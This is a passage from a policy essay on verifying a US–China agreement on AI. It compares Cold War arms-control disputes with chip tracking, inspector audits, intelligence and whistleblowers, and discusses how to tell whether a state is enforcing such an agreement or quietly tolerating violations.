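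Another dispute concerned telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed both sides to encrypt it unless that made verification harder. When the Americans complained about Soviet encryption, the Soviets asked which data they needed. The Americans would not say, because the answer would have revealed what they could intercept. The commission's privacy did not help, because the Americans were hiding their methods from the Soviets themselves.

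Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, thought the commission had become a place to bury Soviet violations. The record before 1980 does not support that, but most of those disputes were easy to settle and concerned objects that both sides knew satellites could see. A dispute over a secret AI project would often be hard to settle and concern something satellites could not see.

### Ways to check an AI agreement

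Suppose Washington and Beijing promised not to train an AI model above a certain size without telling each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance with such rules. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

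In chip tracking, a trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The parties could share this evidence freely, since they would all know the method, though a state might not want its rival to have a map of its military data centres. The location also doesn't show what the chip is doing. A smuggled chip can stop replying, and a government that preferred to overlook a breach could blame faulty hardware for missing chips. Trust is also a problem. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would require location checks on exported AI chips, and in July of that year Chinese regulators summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it sold there, which Nvidia denied having built.

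Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips and measure how much power they draw. They are there by agreement, so using their evidence exposes no spy. But the developer will not want them to see its model. The developer could instead keep sealed records of what each group of chips did every hour. Inspectors would pick some of these records at random and repeat the work on a guarded computer that both sides trust, which would report only whether the results match. If they checked 1% of the records, a forbidden project that filled 200 of them would go undetected with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. One that filled only 20 would go undetected 82% of the time. Random selection also makes it harder to avoid an unwelcome discovery, because nobody chooses where to look. A reluctant government could still agree to inspect only declared sites, as the IAEA mostly did before 1991.

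Intelligence agencies would have to find undeclared data centres, and the disclosure dilemma is at its worst here. A satellite image of a large building with cooling equipment is fairly safe to share, but an intercepted message from the engineers inside is not. A state that held such a message could keep it secret and use it to decide where to request an inspection, so that the inspectors gather their own evidence. This works only if the agreement allows inspections on suspicion, and if the requests are not so accurate that the other side starts looking for the leak. It also leaves that state to decide whether to request an inspection at all. If Washington wanted to protect a trade truce, it could choose not to act on the message, and nobody else would know there had been anything to inspect.

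Whistleblowers can reveal what chips are used for, which satellite images cannot show. Their evidence is often difficult to share because a document that only a few people have read can reveal who leaked it. A government can ignore or prosecute whistleblowers, but unlike its own intelligence officers, they may go to the press. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers to federal authorities, the state's attorney general or some of their colleagues, but it does not mention foreign inspectors. A Chinese engineer who told an international body about a military project could face charges of revealing state secrets. Whistleblowers would therefore probably expose more American breaches than Chinese ones, and Washington might resent an agreement that relied on them.

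All four methods are easier to apply to a limit on computing power than to a rule about how armies use AI, such as the rule on human involvement that Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed on in Shenzhen. Satellite images can't show whether an officer read an AI's recommendation before approving it, and neither government appears to have said how the other could check compliance.

### Enforcement or toleration

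A state enforces an agreement confidentially when it privately tells the violator what it knows, demands a change and is prepared to act if none comes. Quiet toleration means letting the violation continue and possibly helping to hide it. Press coverage initially looks the same in both cases.

A government can hide another state's nuclear programme while privately pushing against it, as Carnegie and Carson point out. When Washington learned in the 1970s that South Korea was seeking a bomb, it privately threatened to withhold loans and military aid. South Korea suspended talks about a plutonium extraction plant in January 1976 and the whole weapons programme that December. Washington had also pressed Israel for years to end its programme, but in 1969 President Nixon probably promised to stop doing so as long as Israel did not test or announce a weapon.

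An outsider can first check whether the violator changed course. If a suspicious data centre's power use dropped sharply after the two sides met, someone may have complained. But the developer might also have finished its work, and a genuine complaint can fail, as complaints about the Krasnoyarsk radar did for six years. The accuser's behaviour is often a better guide. A government that means to enforce an agreement keeps collecting evidence, asks for inspections, and treats its friends much as it treats its rivals. A government that would rather not know about violations asks its experts only narrow questions or stops funding its monitoring satellites.

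The parties could make this easier to judge by publishing some of the record after a delay. The Senate could see in 1978 how the missile disputes had ended because the State Department described them a few years afterward. An AI inspectorate could report each year how many complaints it had received, how many had led to an inspection and how many remained open, then release the details after five years unless they would expose a source. With only two parties, even the yearly numbers would lead people to guess who had accused whom. That risk seems acceptable, because without the numbers outsiders couldn't tell whether a quiet year meant that nobody had cheated or that nobody had been willing to raise a complaint.
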